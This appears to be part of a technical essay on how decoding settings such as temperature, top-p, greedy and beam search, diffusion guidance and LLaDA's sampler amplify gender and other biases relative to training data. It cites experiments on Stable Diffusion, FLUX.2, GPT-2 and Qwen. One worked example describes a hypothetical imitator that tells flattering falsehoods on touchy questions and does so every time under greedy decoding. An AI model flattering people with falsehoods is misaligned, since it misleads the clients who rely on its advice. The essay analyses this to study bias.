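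Network size also mattered. Small networks amplified the pattern a lot, probably because they could learn only the easy cue. Medium networks amplified it least, and large ones somewhat more. Hall and colleagues suspect that the large networks used the group cue to become more confident in answers they could already get from the picture. More training data reduced amplification once the training set was reasonably large. Very small training sets also produced less amplification, because the networks failed to learn the pattern.

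All of these figures count only the label each network rated likeliest, so they mix what the networks learned with the effect of always choosing the likeliest answer. There is one hint that learning alone can contribute to amplification. Among larger networks, amplification rose with overconfidence, such as giving answers 90% probability but being right less often than that. An overconfident network's probabilities are already too extreme, so sampling from them would also exaggerate patterns in the data. However, the relation was weak, and it was reversed among small networks.

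Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out a mathematical theory that covers some of the same ground, but "amplification" has a different meaning there. Their subject is the gap in *test error* between two groups. They compare the gap under one shared model, f, with the gap when each group s has a model of its own, f_s:

amplification = |error₂(f) − error₁(f)| / |error₂(f₂) − error₁(f₁)|.

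A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap. The theory covers ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs while penalizing large weights. It also covers a version with an adjustable width that imitates a larger or smaller neural network. It predicts that the ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading cues. Models with more parameters than training examples tended to widen the gap, and stopping training earlier or penalizing large weights more heavily could prevent this.

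Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 5% of the red handwritten digits and 25% of the green ones in a training set. A network trained only on the green digits did much worse than one trained only on the red digits, but one trained on both did about equally well on each color, since the cleaner red examples helped it classify the green ones.

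Regression doesn't involve choosing the highest-scoring label, so these effects come from learning alone. But they don't establish that learning alone exaggerates stereotypes, because a model could be worse at recognizing women than men without showing too many women as nurses.

### Top labels that still match the data

Always choosing the top label doesn't guarantee amplification either. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took small pictures labeled "animal" or "object" and changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". Most cats were still labeled animals, so the most accurate classifier would call every cat an animal. They trained a large network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new pictures, the network called about 30% of the cats objects but rarely did so for other animals.

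A much simpler program shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. For a cat, that training picture will usually be another cat, and 30% of the training cats are mislabeled. The program never samples anything, but over many cats it makes mistakes at the same rate as the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a general version of this for the nearest-picture method and conjectured that large networks behave similarly if they fit their training data exactly.

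The match also appears when nobody has tampered with the labels. AlexNet, an early image classifier, chose the right one of 1,000 categories only 56.5% of the time, but it nearly always recognized dogs as dogs. It was often wrong about which dogs were terriers, yet it called 20.9% of dogs terriers, close to the true 22.4%.

This holds only for groups the network can learn to recognize. A simpler network that couldn't tell cats from dogs did not reproduce the 30%, and neither did the large network when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped its training early. The imSitu models evidently don't match their data this way, presumably because they don't fit their training labels exactly.

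If a careless annotator had caused the mislabeled cats, the fully trained network would be repeating the annotator's error at the same rate as the annotator. So we can't infer amplification just because a system chooses top labels. We have to count how often the error appears in its outputs and in its training data.

### Image generators and their captions

Classifiers are usually designed to choose the highest-scoring label. But an image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If imitation copies stereotypes without amplifying them, the generator's pictures should show men and women in roughly the same proportions as its training data.

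At first sight they don't. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training images whose captions mention the same occupation. If women appear in G percent of the generated pictures and T percent of the training images, the amplification for an occupation is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

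which is positive when the generated pictures are further from an even split. The average was 12.57 points. Then they made the comparison fairer, step by step:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender and are worded most like the prompts | 4.35 |
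| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The first correction alone removes the apparent amplification for engineers, whose generated pictures match the training images with ungendered captions. The second accounts for subtler differences between captions and prompts. A caption containing the word "president" may refer to the president of a basketball team or a local business association, but when Stable Diffusion is asked for the face of a president, it tends to produce a head of state, often an American one. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation closest in meaning to the prompt. For presidents, the matching images were mostly official portraits of world leaders.

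The 0.68 in the last row slightly understates how much the generator exaggerates. More than half of the captions state a gender, and the generator followed the stated gender 98% of the time, which left almost no room for exaggeration. For captions that don't state a gender, the figure was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically different from zero.

The 4.35 is an average over prompts whose results varied widely. The remaining amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", too little to distinguish from zero, and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could even reverse the majority gender. Portraits of attorneys showed mostly men, while pictures of attorneys "at work" showed mostly women. The averages also leave out occupations where the generated pictures leaned the opposite way from the training images, so they measure only the exaggeration of an existing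 lean.

About two thirds of the original gap therefore came from comparing dissimilar captions. Seshadri and colleagues think that further mismatches of this kind may explain some of the rest. The software that turns the prompt into numbers for the generator may also contribute, because other people trained it earlier on data that aren't public. The procedure that produces the picture is another possible cause.

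### Is guidance a kind of sharpening?

Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*, which makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. At each step, a setting called *guidance* increases the prompt's influence on the picture. Users turn it up because the pictures then fit the prompt better and often look better, but the pictures also vary less.

Let p(x) be the probability of picture x when there is no prompt, and p(y | x) the probability that a picture like x goes with prompt y. As Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, set it out, guidance of strength w aims for

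p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^w.

At w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and the generator's target is the distribution it has learned for that prompt. Raising w above 1 shifts probability from pictures that fit the prompt loosely to pictures that fit it well.

We can work out what this does to gender in a simplified case where all pictures of women fit the prompt equally well, and so do all pictures of men. Let r be the share of women for the prompt without extra guidance, u their share with no prompt at all, and s their share with guidance. Then

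log(s / (1 − s)) = w · log(r / (1 − r)) + (1 − w) · log(u / (1 − u)).

This has the same form as the equation for the amplification slope, and the slope is w. If the unprompted pictures are evenly split, the last term vanishes and guidance is exactly sharpening, with a temperature of 1/w. If they aren't, guidance pushes each occupation away from u instead of away from 50%. With w = 2, the shares of women come out like this:

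| Before guidance | After, if unprompted pictures are 50% women | After, if unprompted pictures are 62% women |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 10% |
| 55% | 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 84% | 77% |

In the right-hand column, a job that starts at 30% women loses 20 points, while one that starts at 70% gains only 7. The job that starts at 55% ends up with a minority of women, which ordinary sharpening would never cause. Guidance pushes pictures toward whatever *distinguishes* pictures for this prompt from pictures in general, which isn't always their most common feature.

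Real pictures of women don't all fit a prompt equally well, and generators only approximate the target distribution. Still, Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. They combined 25 occupations with four prompts and compared low guidance with high guidance:

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: majority grew in | 75.0% of cases | 96.2% of cases |
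| Average growth where it grew | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Mostly female jobs: majority grew in | 70.8% of cases | 39.6% of cases |
| Average growth where it grew | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

"Mostly male" here refers to the American workforce. Guidance left the share of women unchanged when it was about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, which suggests that both models produce more women than men without a prompt. Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the blank prompt, which the software uses to represent "no prompt", toward men. These balance points moved to 52% and 50%, and much of the difference between male and female jobs disappeared.

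So guidance does amplify stereotypes, and by a good deal in newer generators. For 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across five guidance settings. In a separate face generator asked for people with blond hair, the share varied by 39 points over a wider range of settings. But much of the imbalance in FLUX.2's pictures was there before guidance. At each occupation's most lopsided setting, the pictures were on average 44 points from an even split, and a version of guidance that Kim and colleagues designed to hold the shares steady reduced this only to 36. These tests compare each generator with itself at other settings, so they isolate what guidance adds but can't show whether the unguided model copies its training data faithfully.

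Guidance may amplify stereotypes less when the prompt is a full caption, which would fit the small amplification that Seshadri and colleagues found with captions. A full caption often mentions clothes or an activity that leaves little doubt about gender, and if the model already gives one gender a probability near 100%, sharpening can barely raise it. A bare prompt such as "a portrait photo of an attorney" leaves gender open, so sharpening can change the probability much more. If that is right, guidance explains some of the 4.35 points that remained for short prompts. However, Seshadri and colleagues kept guidance at one fixed setting, so their results can't separate its contribution from everything else.

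The number of steps that a diffusion model takes to remove noise also affects bias, as guidance does. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues varied this number in *How I Met Your Bias* (2025). With few steps, the pictures showed less bias than the training data, and with many steps they showed more, although they looked about equally good except at the lowest setting. People don't choose the number of steps to favor likely pictures, so a generator's bias can differ from that of its data without deliberate sharpening.

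Correcting a generator at a single guidance setting is therefore risky. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to show men and women more equally at the default guidance of 7.5. When they varied the guidance between 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women in its images moved by an average of 19.3 points. Their steadier version of guidance reduced the average change to 9.4 points.

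## What do greedy, beam and low-temperature decoding do to an imitator?

Language models have decoding settings that do to text much what guidance does to pictures. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. It adds one token at a time:

1. The model takes everything written so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
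2. The decoding procedure may change these probabilities.
3. The procedure picks a token and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares picking a token at random to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. Plain sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, plain sampling produces each text with the probability the model assigns it.

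### Temperature and truncation

Temperature resizes the pieces before the dart is thrown. If p(v) is the probability of token v, a temperature of T changes it to

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing this by the same expression for another token w cancels the sum:

p_T(v) / p_T(w) = (p(v) / p(w))^(1/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. In a choice between two options, this multiplies the log-odds by 1/T, so the amplification slope is 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 gives a slope of 2. Temperatures above 1 give slopes below 1 and bring the options' probabilities closer together.

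*Truncation* removes the least likely tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1, which doesn't change the odds between the tokens it keeps. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. A fixed k works badly because after "The capital of France is" nearly all the probability is on one token, while after "The story begins with" many tokens are reasonable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

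Developers often combine temperature with top-p, and the order affects which answers survive. They usually apply temperature first, as *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) also does. On routine questions, top-p alone with p = 0.75 keeps both the adviser's sound answers (60%) and his flattering falsehoods (30%). If a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, the sound answers rise to 78%, which already exceeds the 75% threshold, so top-p removes the flattering ones.

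*Greedy decoding* doesn't throw a dart at all. It takes the most likely token at every step, which is also what temperature approaches as T nears zero. If a single pick settles which kind of answer the imitator gives, the adviser's rates become:

| Decoding | Routine questions: sound / flattering / reckless | Touchy questions: sound / flattering / reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60% / 30% / 10% | 30% / 60% / 10% |
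| Temperature 0.5 | 78% / 20% / 2% | 20% / 78% / 2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 67% / 33% / 0% | 33% / 67% / 0% |
| Greedy | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

Sharpening makes reckless answers rarer everywhere, but it makes flattery more common on touchy questions and rarer on routine ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate of flattery rises only from 45% under plain sampling to 50% under greedy decoding. Anyone who checked only that average would miss that the greedy imitator flatters every client who asks a touchy question and nobody else.

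### Sharpening tokens or whole texts

Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, so it can miss the most likely text. *Beam search* looks further by keeping several partial texts at once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out the steps for a beam of width B:

1. Extend each partial text in the beam by every possible token.
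2. Multiply the probabilities to score each extended text.
3. Keep the B texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. At the end, return the B texts that are still in the beam.

A system that needs a single reply then takes the most likely of these texts. Beam search with width 1 is greedy decoding. Wider beams usually find more likely texts, but they can still miss the most likely one.

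To see how much the procedures can differ, suppose a reply starts with the word *a* 40% of the time and *b* 60%. Only one continuation can follow *a*, while six equally likely ones can follow *b*. The *a* text therefore has a probability of 0.4, and each *b* text has 0.1.

| Procedure | Replies that start with *a* |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 100% |
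| Temperature 0.5 on each token | 31% |
| Squared probabilities of whole texts | 73% |

Greedy decoding picks *b* because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Beam search keeps both words for one more step and returns the *a* text, which is four times as likely as any *b* text. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds between the two words, which gives *b* a share of 0.36 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives the *a* text a weight of 0.16 and each of the six *b* texts a weight of 0.01, so *a* has a share of 0.16 / 0.22, or 73%.

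Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that low temperature and whole-text sharpening are different in general. With an exponent α = 1/T, the weight of a first word is

- (Σ p(text))^α under temperature,
- Σ p(text)^α under whole-text sharpening,

where each sum covers every text that starts with that word. Temperature adds first and raises to the power afterward, so it doesn't matter how many continuations share the probability. Whole-text sharpening penalizes a word whose probability is spread over many of them. If a kind of behavior has a share p and n equally likely wordings, squaring gives it a weight of p²/n.

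This matters for human failings because some can be worded in fewer ways than the alternative. Suppose *a* begins a stock compliment and *b* begins a criticism with six equally likely wordings. Flattery is then less common than criticism, at 40%, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to 31%. Sharpening whole texts instead raises it to 73%. Temperature can also raise it to 73% if the six criticisms begin with six different words, because each of those words then has a probability of only 0.1 at the first step, compared with 0.4 for the compliment. A slope of 1/T therefore describes a single choice between two tokens, and the slope for a kind of behavior can be quite different.

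Nobody can sharpen whole texts exactly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that approximations mostly act as searches for likely text. One of them works with 64 candidate texts at a time. Within 64 tokens, a few candidates carried so much of the weight that the effective number was only about 8, and the final candidates came from just 6 distinct beginnings. A simpler method that regularly kept and copied the most likely partial texts reproduced most of the accuracy gains.

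### Why the likeliest text is untypical

If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) uses this example to show that the most likely outcome can look nothing like a typical one. Almost every real sequence has around 51 heads, because a huge number of sequences do and only one has 100. Similarly, a writer often picks the most predictable next word but almost never does so for a whole page.

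Holtzman and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-2, an early language model. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each procedure and counted how many ended by repeating a phrase at least three times. They also calculated *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step.

| | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
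| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |

Plain sampling looped about as often as people do, while greedy decoding looped more than 260 times as often. This is partly because each time the model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Holtzman and colleagues also suggest that people avoid saying what the reader can already guess, which would keep human text away from the most predictable wording however good the model is.

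Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning can also get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025) studied a small model trained to imitate a larger one. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, the small model looped in 30% of its answers and the larger one in 4%. A perfect copy would have looped as often as the original, so they attribute the difference to errors in learning, which greedy decoding then magnifies.

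One of their explanations works like the example with six continuations. Suppose the larger model takes a useful next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell which of five possible next steps is the useful one, it minimizes its training loss by giving each of them a probability of 14% and going back 30%. With plain sampling it goes back 30% of the time, as the larger model does, but with greedy decoding it goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle with this structure and found many loops at low temperature and far fewer at higher temperatures.

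Perfect learning wouldn't always prevent this. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a hypothetical scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of ten bad texts occasionally replaces a good one. Each good abstract has a probability of about 10^-30. If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad text has a probability of about 10^-13, far higher than that of any good abstract. A perfect model would therefore produce a bad text every time if it returned its mode, the single most likely output, but only about once in a trillion tries if it sampled.

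Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the exact mode, or single most likely output, of LLaMA-7B, a base model, on 1,000 requests. For 70.7% of them, the mode was no text at all. They argue that this happens because an empty answer can be written in only one way. Translation and story models often had empty modes too, but their most likely outputs of a fixed length were nearly always fluent if that length left room for a sentence.

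Other researchers put more weight on modeling errors. When every text has a tiny probability, a small error can change which one is most probable. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) shows how unusual the texts chosen by beam search can be. In tests of translation between languages with little training data, on a new kind of text, the beam search output appeared among 1,000 plain samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences.

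### Why developers sharpen anyway

Plain sampling also has a weakness, which shows in the perplexity of GPT-2's samples (22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text). In training, the loss rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to a token that then occurs, but only slightly when it spreads a little probability over tokens that make no sense. Reserving 3% for such tokens adds about 0.03 to the loss per token. Aboulalaâ points out that over 500 tokens, a model with a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step will almost certainly pick one, and everything it writes afterward has to follow from that token.

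Mild sharpening can therefore bring a model's text closer to its demonstrator's. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 brought perplexity to 13.13, near the human figure. It also scored 0.97, against 0.67 for plain sampling, on a test of how hard generated text is to tell apart from human text. To run the test, Holtzman and colleagues had to mix some of the original probabilities back in, because pure top-p sampling rules out many words that people occasionally use. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the distribution the model has learned, which may differ from what people do.

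Sharpening can also make the output better than a faithful imitation would be. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. A faithful sample contains ten mistakes on average, but the most likely story contains none, because the correct spelling of every word is the more likely one. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, found that a base model got more arithmetic right with greedy decoding than at a temperature of 1, though two instruction-tuned models hardly changed.

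Searching for likely text works best when the input largely determines the output. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) notes that in translation, beams of width 3 to 5 usually beat greedy decoding. Quality falls once the beam gets too wide, which researchers call the beam search curse. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as poorly suited to dialogue and stories, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems no longer use it.

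Many developers have moved away from low temperatures as well. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default to 1.0 for programmers using their models, while DeepSeek uses 0.6 on its website, which corresponds to a slope of 1.67. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that lower temperatures can cause loops and worse reasoning, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says that the model ignores any temperature programmers set. But these models have all gone through post-training, which often sharpens the probabilities before decoding starts, and a temperature of 1 leaves that sharpening in place.

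### In what sense is this optimization?

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, argue that all the common procedures except beam search solve versions of one optimization problem at each step. The procedure chooses new probabilities q to maximize

Σ q(v) · log p(v) + T · entropy(q),

where entropy measures how spread out q is. With T = 0, the best choice is to put everything on the most likely token, which is greedy decoding. With larger T, the solution is the temperature formula. Top-k and top-p solve the same problem with some tokens ruled out.

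Plain sampling also solves it, at T = 1, so calling decoding "optimization" doesn't by itself separate copying from exaggeration. Rearranging the same expression does:

(1 − T) · Σ q(v) · log p(v) − T · KL(q, p).

The KL term is zero when q equals p, so it rewards copying. The other term favors tokens that are likely under p. At T = 1 only the KL term remains, and at T = 0 only the other term does. Talwar and colleagues proved a matching result for whole texts. They showed that sharpening a model's distribution over texts is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward is the model's own log-probability, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

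These decoding methods select for the model's own probability, which contains no estimate of what anyone values. Maximizing a score for client delight made every answer reckless because the score overrated reckless answers. Greedy decoding removes reckless answers because they are uncommon. It puts a fault in every answer only where that fault is already the most likely choice, as flattery is on touchy questions.

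A developer can still use probability as a proxy for quality. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared the probability of sentences with human ratings. Ratings generally rose with probability up to a point, then fell, and the most likely sentences were surprisingly poor. Gao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they optimized learned reward scores.

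In a single choice among K options, the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/K, so sharpening can make no option more than K times as frequent. The adviser has three kinds of answer, so its limit is 3, and the largest actual increase is from 60% to 100%. The same limit applies to whole texts, but K is then the number of possible texts, so a search for the most likely text can turn a one-in-a-trillion failing into a certainty.

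## How much bias does decoding add by itself?

If the decoding changes but the model and prompts stay the same, any lasting difference in the output comes from the decoding. Researchers have made this comparison for translations, stories, survey answers and court decisions. The effects range from almost nothing to reducing women from a majority to a small minority.

The natural baseline is sampling at a temperature of 1. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) tested it by having a language model choose between brands, including Pampers, in 1,000 runs. At that temperature, the average market share in the sampled choices was nearly identical to the share in the model's probabilities. Higher temperatures made the market shares more even.

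### Beam search in translation

Some of the early evidence comes from *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to translate between German and English and compared their output with human translations. With plain sampling, the models' word and phrase frequencies differed from the human ones about as much as two batches of human translations differed from each other.

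They also counted sentences that the system had mostly copied from the original instead of translating. Plain sampling produced these at nearly the same rate as they appear in the training data, while beam search produced more. This is a small but direct example of sampling reproducing an error and a search for likely text amplifying it.

Beam search also shifted toward whichever gender of pronoun was more common in the training data, even when it was more common for reasons unrelated to gender. In English the shift was toward male pronouns, and in German toward "sie", which counts as female but is more common than "er" ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

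The most striking result from this work is the least reliable, because it compares models with different amounts of training. Where the human translation had "she", the system wrote "she" 35% of the time with sampling and 4% with beam search. Beam search improves scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by about 14 points, so to compare systems of equal quality, Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam search model after a third of one pass through the data. A model with so little training may not have learned when to write "she", so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from decoding. The results on copying and on the overall share of each pronoun are better evidence because they come from fully trained models.

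Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, kept the model fixed while they widened the beam from 4 to 20. Their test sentences mention people by profession and include a pronoun that reveals the person's gender. Accuracy at translating the gender fell slightly, from 60.1% to 59.0% in German and from 47.8% to 46.4% in Spanish. Both settings search for likely text, so this measures only the effect of searching harder. When another program worked out whom the pronoun referred to and picked a matching translation from the 20 candidates, accuracy rose to 72.9% in German and 60.2% in Spanish, which shows that the model had often ranked a correct translation below a wrong one.

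### How LLaDA discards minority options

Decoding can add much more bias in *masked diffusion* language models. One of them is LLaDA, whose default decoding had an amplification slope of 1.80 across 60 occupations. It starts with a row of blanks and repeats three steps until none are left:

1. The model gives every token a probability at every blank.
2. The sampler draws a token for each blank.
3. The sampler keeps a few of the drawn tokens and turns the other positions back into blanks.

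By default, LLaDA keeps the drawn tokens that had the highest probabilities. Che and colleagues call this *peeking*, because a position's chance of being kept depends on which token was drawn there. LLaDA can therefore draw an unlikely token and then discard it.

Suppose a blank has a 60% chance of "he" and a 40% chance of "she", and the sampler keeps a drawn "he" 60% of the time and a drawn "she" 30% of the time. In each round, the blank becomes "he" with probability 0.36 and "she" with probability 0.12. Otherwise, the sampler draws again. The final share of "she" is 0.12 / 0.48, or 25%. In one real step, a position where the sampler had drawn "She" ranked 25th of 28. If the sampler had ranked positions by their most likely token instead of the drawn one, that position would have ranked 3rd.

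Che and colleagues estimate that peeking multiplies the odds in favor of the likelier gender by about 2.3 in LLaDA. At a temperature of 1, a gender with a 40% probability would then appear 22% of the time. The factor is about 50 for Dream, a similar model where peeking is optional, because Dream ranks the draws by probabilities that a low temperature has already sharpened.

To measure what the sampler adds, Che and colleagues first estimated the model's own probability that a story's main character is a woman, which they call its *belief*. They ran the model once on a completely blank story, found the early position where a gendered pronoun was most likely, and took the female share of the pronoun probability there. To check this kind of measure, they generated 120 stories for each occupation with slow but faithful sampling, one token at a time at a temperature of 1. A version of the measure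 that covers all the pronouns in a story had a correlation of 0.97 with the sampled stories, and its female share was only 2.6 points higher.

They then had LLaDA write 20 stories for each of three prompts per occupation, at a temperature of 0.5. In these stories, 21% of managers were women, compared with a belief of 66%.

Peeking explains only part of this. When Che and colleagues changed one line of code so that the ranking ignored which token came up, the slope fell from 1.80 to 1.53, so most of the excess over 1 remained. This is unsurprising, because the temperature sharpens the distribution anyway. Neither slope explains the reversal for managers, which comes from LLaDA's separate bias toward men.

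That lean comes from the order in which LLaDA fills the blanks. It starts where it is most confident, and the words it writes there tend to suit a man. By the time it fills in the first pronoun, the rest of the text has often determined the gender. Che and colleagues tested this with prompts for which the belief was close to even. They saved unfinished stories just before the first gendered word and completed them all in random order. Men made up 69% of the main characters when LLaDA had begun the story in order of confidence, and 49% when it had begun in random order. Writing faster also made the lean stronger, with the share of men rising from 55% at one token per step to 80% at four.

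Ordinary models can also be sensitive to earlier words that should make no difference. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender. Adding a sentence with a pronoun for somebody else weakened or removed the link between the models' choices and gender stereotypes, and that pronoun became the best predictor of the choices.

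### Raising the temperature or deciding first

If low temperature and peeking both favor the majority, raising the temperature might seem to be a simple repair. Che and colleagues tried it with and without peeking:

| Temperature | Slope with peeking | Slope without peeking | Fluency without peeking (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 2.75 |
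| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

With peeking, the slope stays well above 1 throughout. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, but the sampler goes on rejecting them. Without peeking, the slope does pass through 1, but the writing falls apart. At a temperature of 1, 87% of the English stories contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. (The slope of 0.76 at that temperature comes from writing two tokens per step. With one per step it was 1.01.)

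Choosing the gender before writing anything else did work. *Fork-first sampling* reads the model's belief about the gender, draws a gender with those probabilities, and puts the matching pronoun where the story's subject is most likely to go. The usual sampler then fills in the rest. This lowered the slope to 1.04 in LLaDA and 1.05 in Dream, and in LLaDA it stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 at every temperature. At least 98% of the stories kept the chosen gender, and fluency improved by 0.45 points in LLaDA. The method requires running the model one extra time.

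A developer can also draw the gender from another distribution. When the target was half women and half men, the results were within 0.6 points of it in LLaDA and 1.4 points in Dream. Stating the gender in the prompt also met the target, but it made the writing less fluent. With this method, the share of LLaDA's stories that remark on the character's gender as unusual rose from 0.3% to 3.4%.

Fork-first sampling removes the bias the sampler adds but does not change the model's belief, including any stereotype in it. It also requires a developer to know in advance which choice matters and to find a single token that determines it. Pronouns and the letters of multiple-choice answers work well. A bias in names, which can take several tokens, would need a different method.

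Che and colleagues also gave the models 250 survey questions and sampled 20 answers to each at a temperature of 1. Peeking cut the variety of answers, measured by entropy, to less than half of what the belief implied. On 14% to 16% of the questions, at least 90% of the answers were identical even though no answer had more than a 70% probability under the belief. Drawing the answer letter first brought the answers as close to the belief as exact sampling would.

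Peeking did not make every kind of error more common. When a text stated a person's pronouns, peeking made LLaDA and Dream no more likely to get them wrong, because the stated pronoun was usually the most likely choice already. For the rarer pronoun "xe", LLaDA's probabilities implied errors in 96% of cases, and its sampled text contained them in 95%. Nearly all of these errors come from the model's probabilities, so a sampler that followed those probabilities more faithfully would still reproduce them.

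Diffusion samplers can introduce errors even when the probabilities they are given are correct. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* by giving several samplers exact probabilities in place of a trained network. They could calculate these probabilities because they used an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before. When the samplers used few steps, pairs of neighboring tokens appeared with the wrong frequencies. For most samplers the error disappeared only when the number of steps approached the number of tokens, and for LLaDA's it remained even then. Token-by-token sampling in an ordinary language model has no such error, because it follows the learned probabilities exactly.

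For image generators, too, it is unclear which decoding settings are most faithful to the model. *How I Met Your Bias* found that, with the model and prompt fixed, the share of Stable Diffusion's lawyers who had the stereotypical gender ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. Between those extremes, the share of exceptions falls by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Roos and colleagues suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model learned. If so, pictures made with few steps understate the model's bias.

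### Ordinary language models

For models that write from left to right, the evidence is less dramatic and depends a good deal on what researchers count. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early base models. The models completed prompts such as "The woman worked as", and a classifier flagged completions that portrayed the person negatively. As the temperature went up, the share of GPT-2's completions that were negative rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men.

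Lower temperatures therefore produced less negative text about everyone but a wider gap between the groups, 11 points instead of 5. Which temperature is better depends on whether one measures the gap or the total amount of negative text. The settings could also change which group did better. In GPT-2, Christians and Muslims swapped places when top-p reached about 0.65. Dhamala and colleagues tried no temperature above 0.9, so they compared stronger with weaker sharpening and had no unsharpened baseline.

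Che and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary post-trained model, as a reference for their story experiment. Its main characters were women in 78.6% of the stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7% with greedy decoding. This 3.1-point change is far smaller than the change for LLaDA's managers.

The likely reason is that Qwen's probabilities were already lopsided on individual prompts. If every prompt had given women a 78.6% share, greedy decoding would have made nearly all the characters women. But if four fifths of the prompts produced women 97% of the time and the rest produced them 5% of the time, the average would still be 78.6%, and always choosing the more likely gender would raise it only to 80%.

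If greedy decoding gives each prompt its majority gender, then 81.7% of Qwen's prompts have a female majority. The remaining prompts can be at most half female, so for the overall share to reach 78.6%, women must average at least about 85% across the female-majority prompts. Post-training could explain why Qwen was so lopsided.

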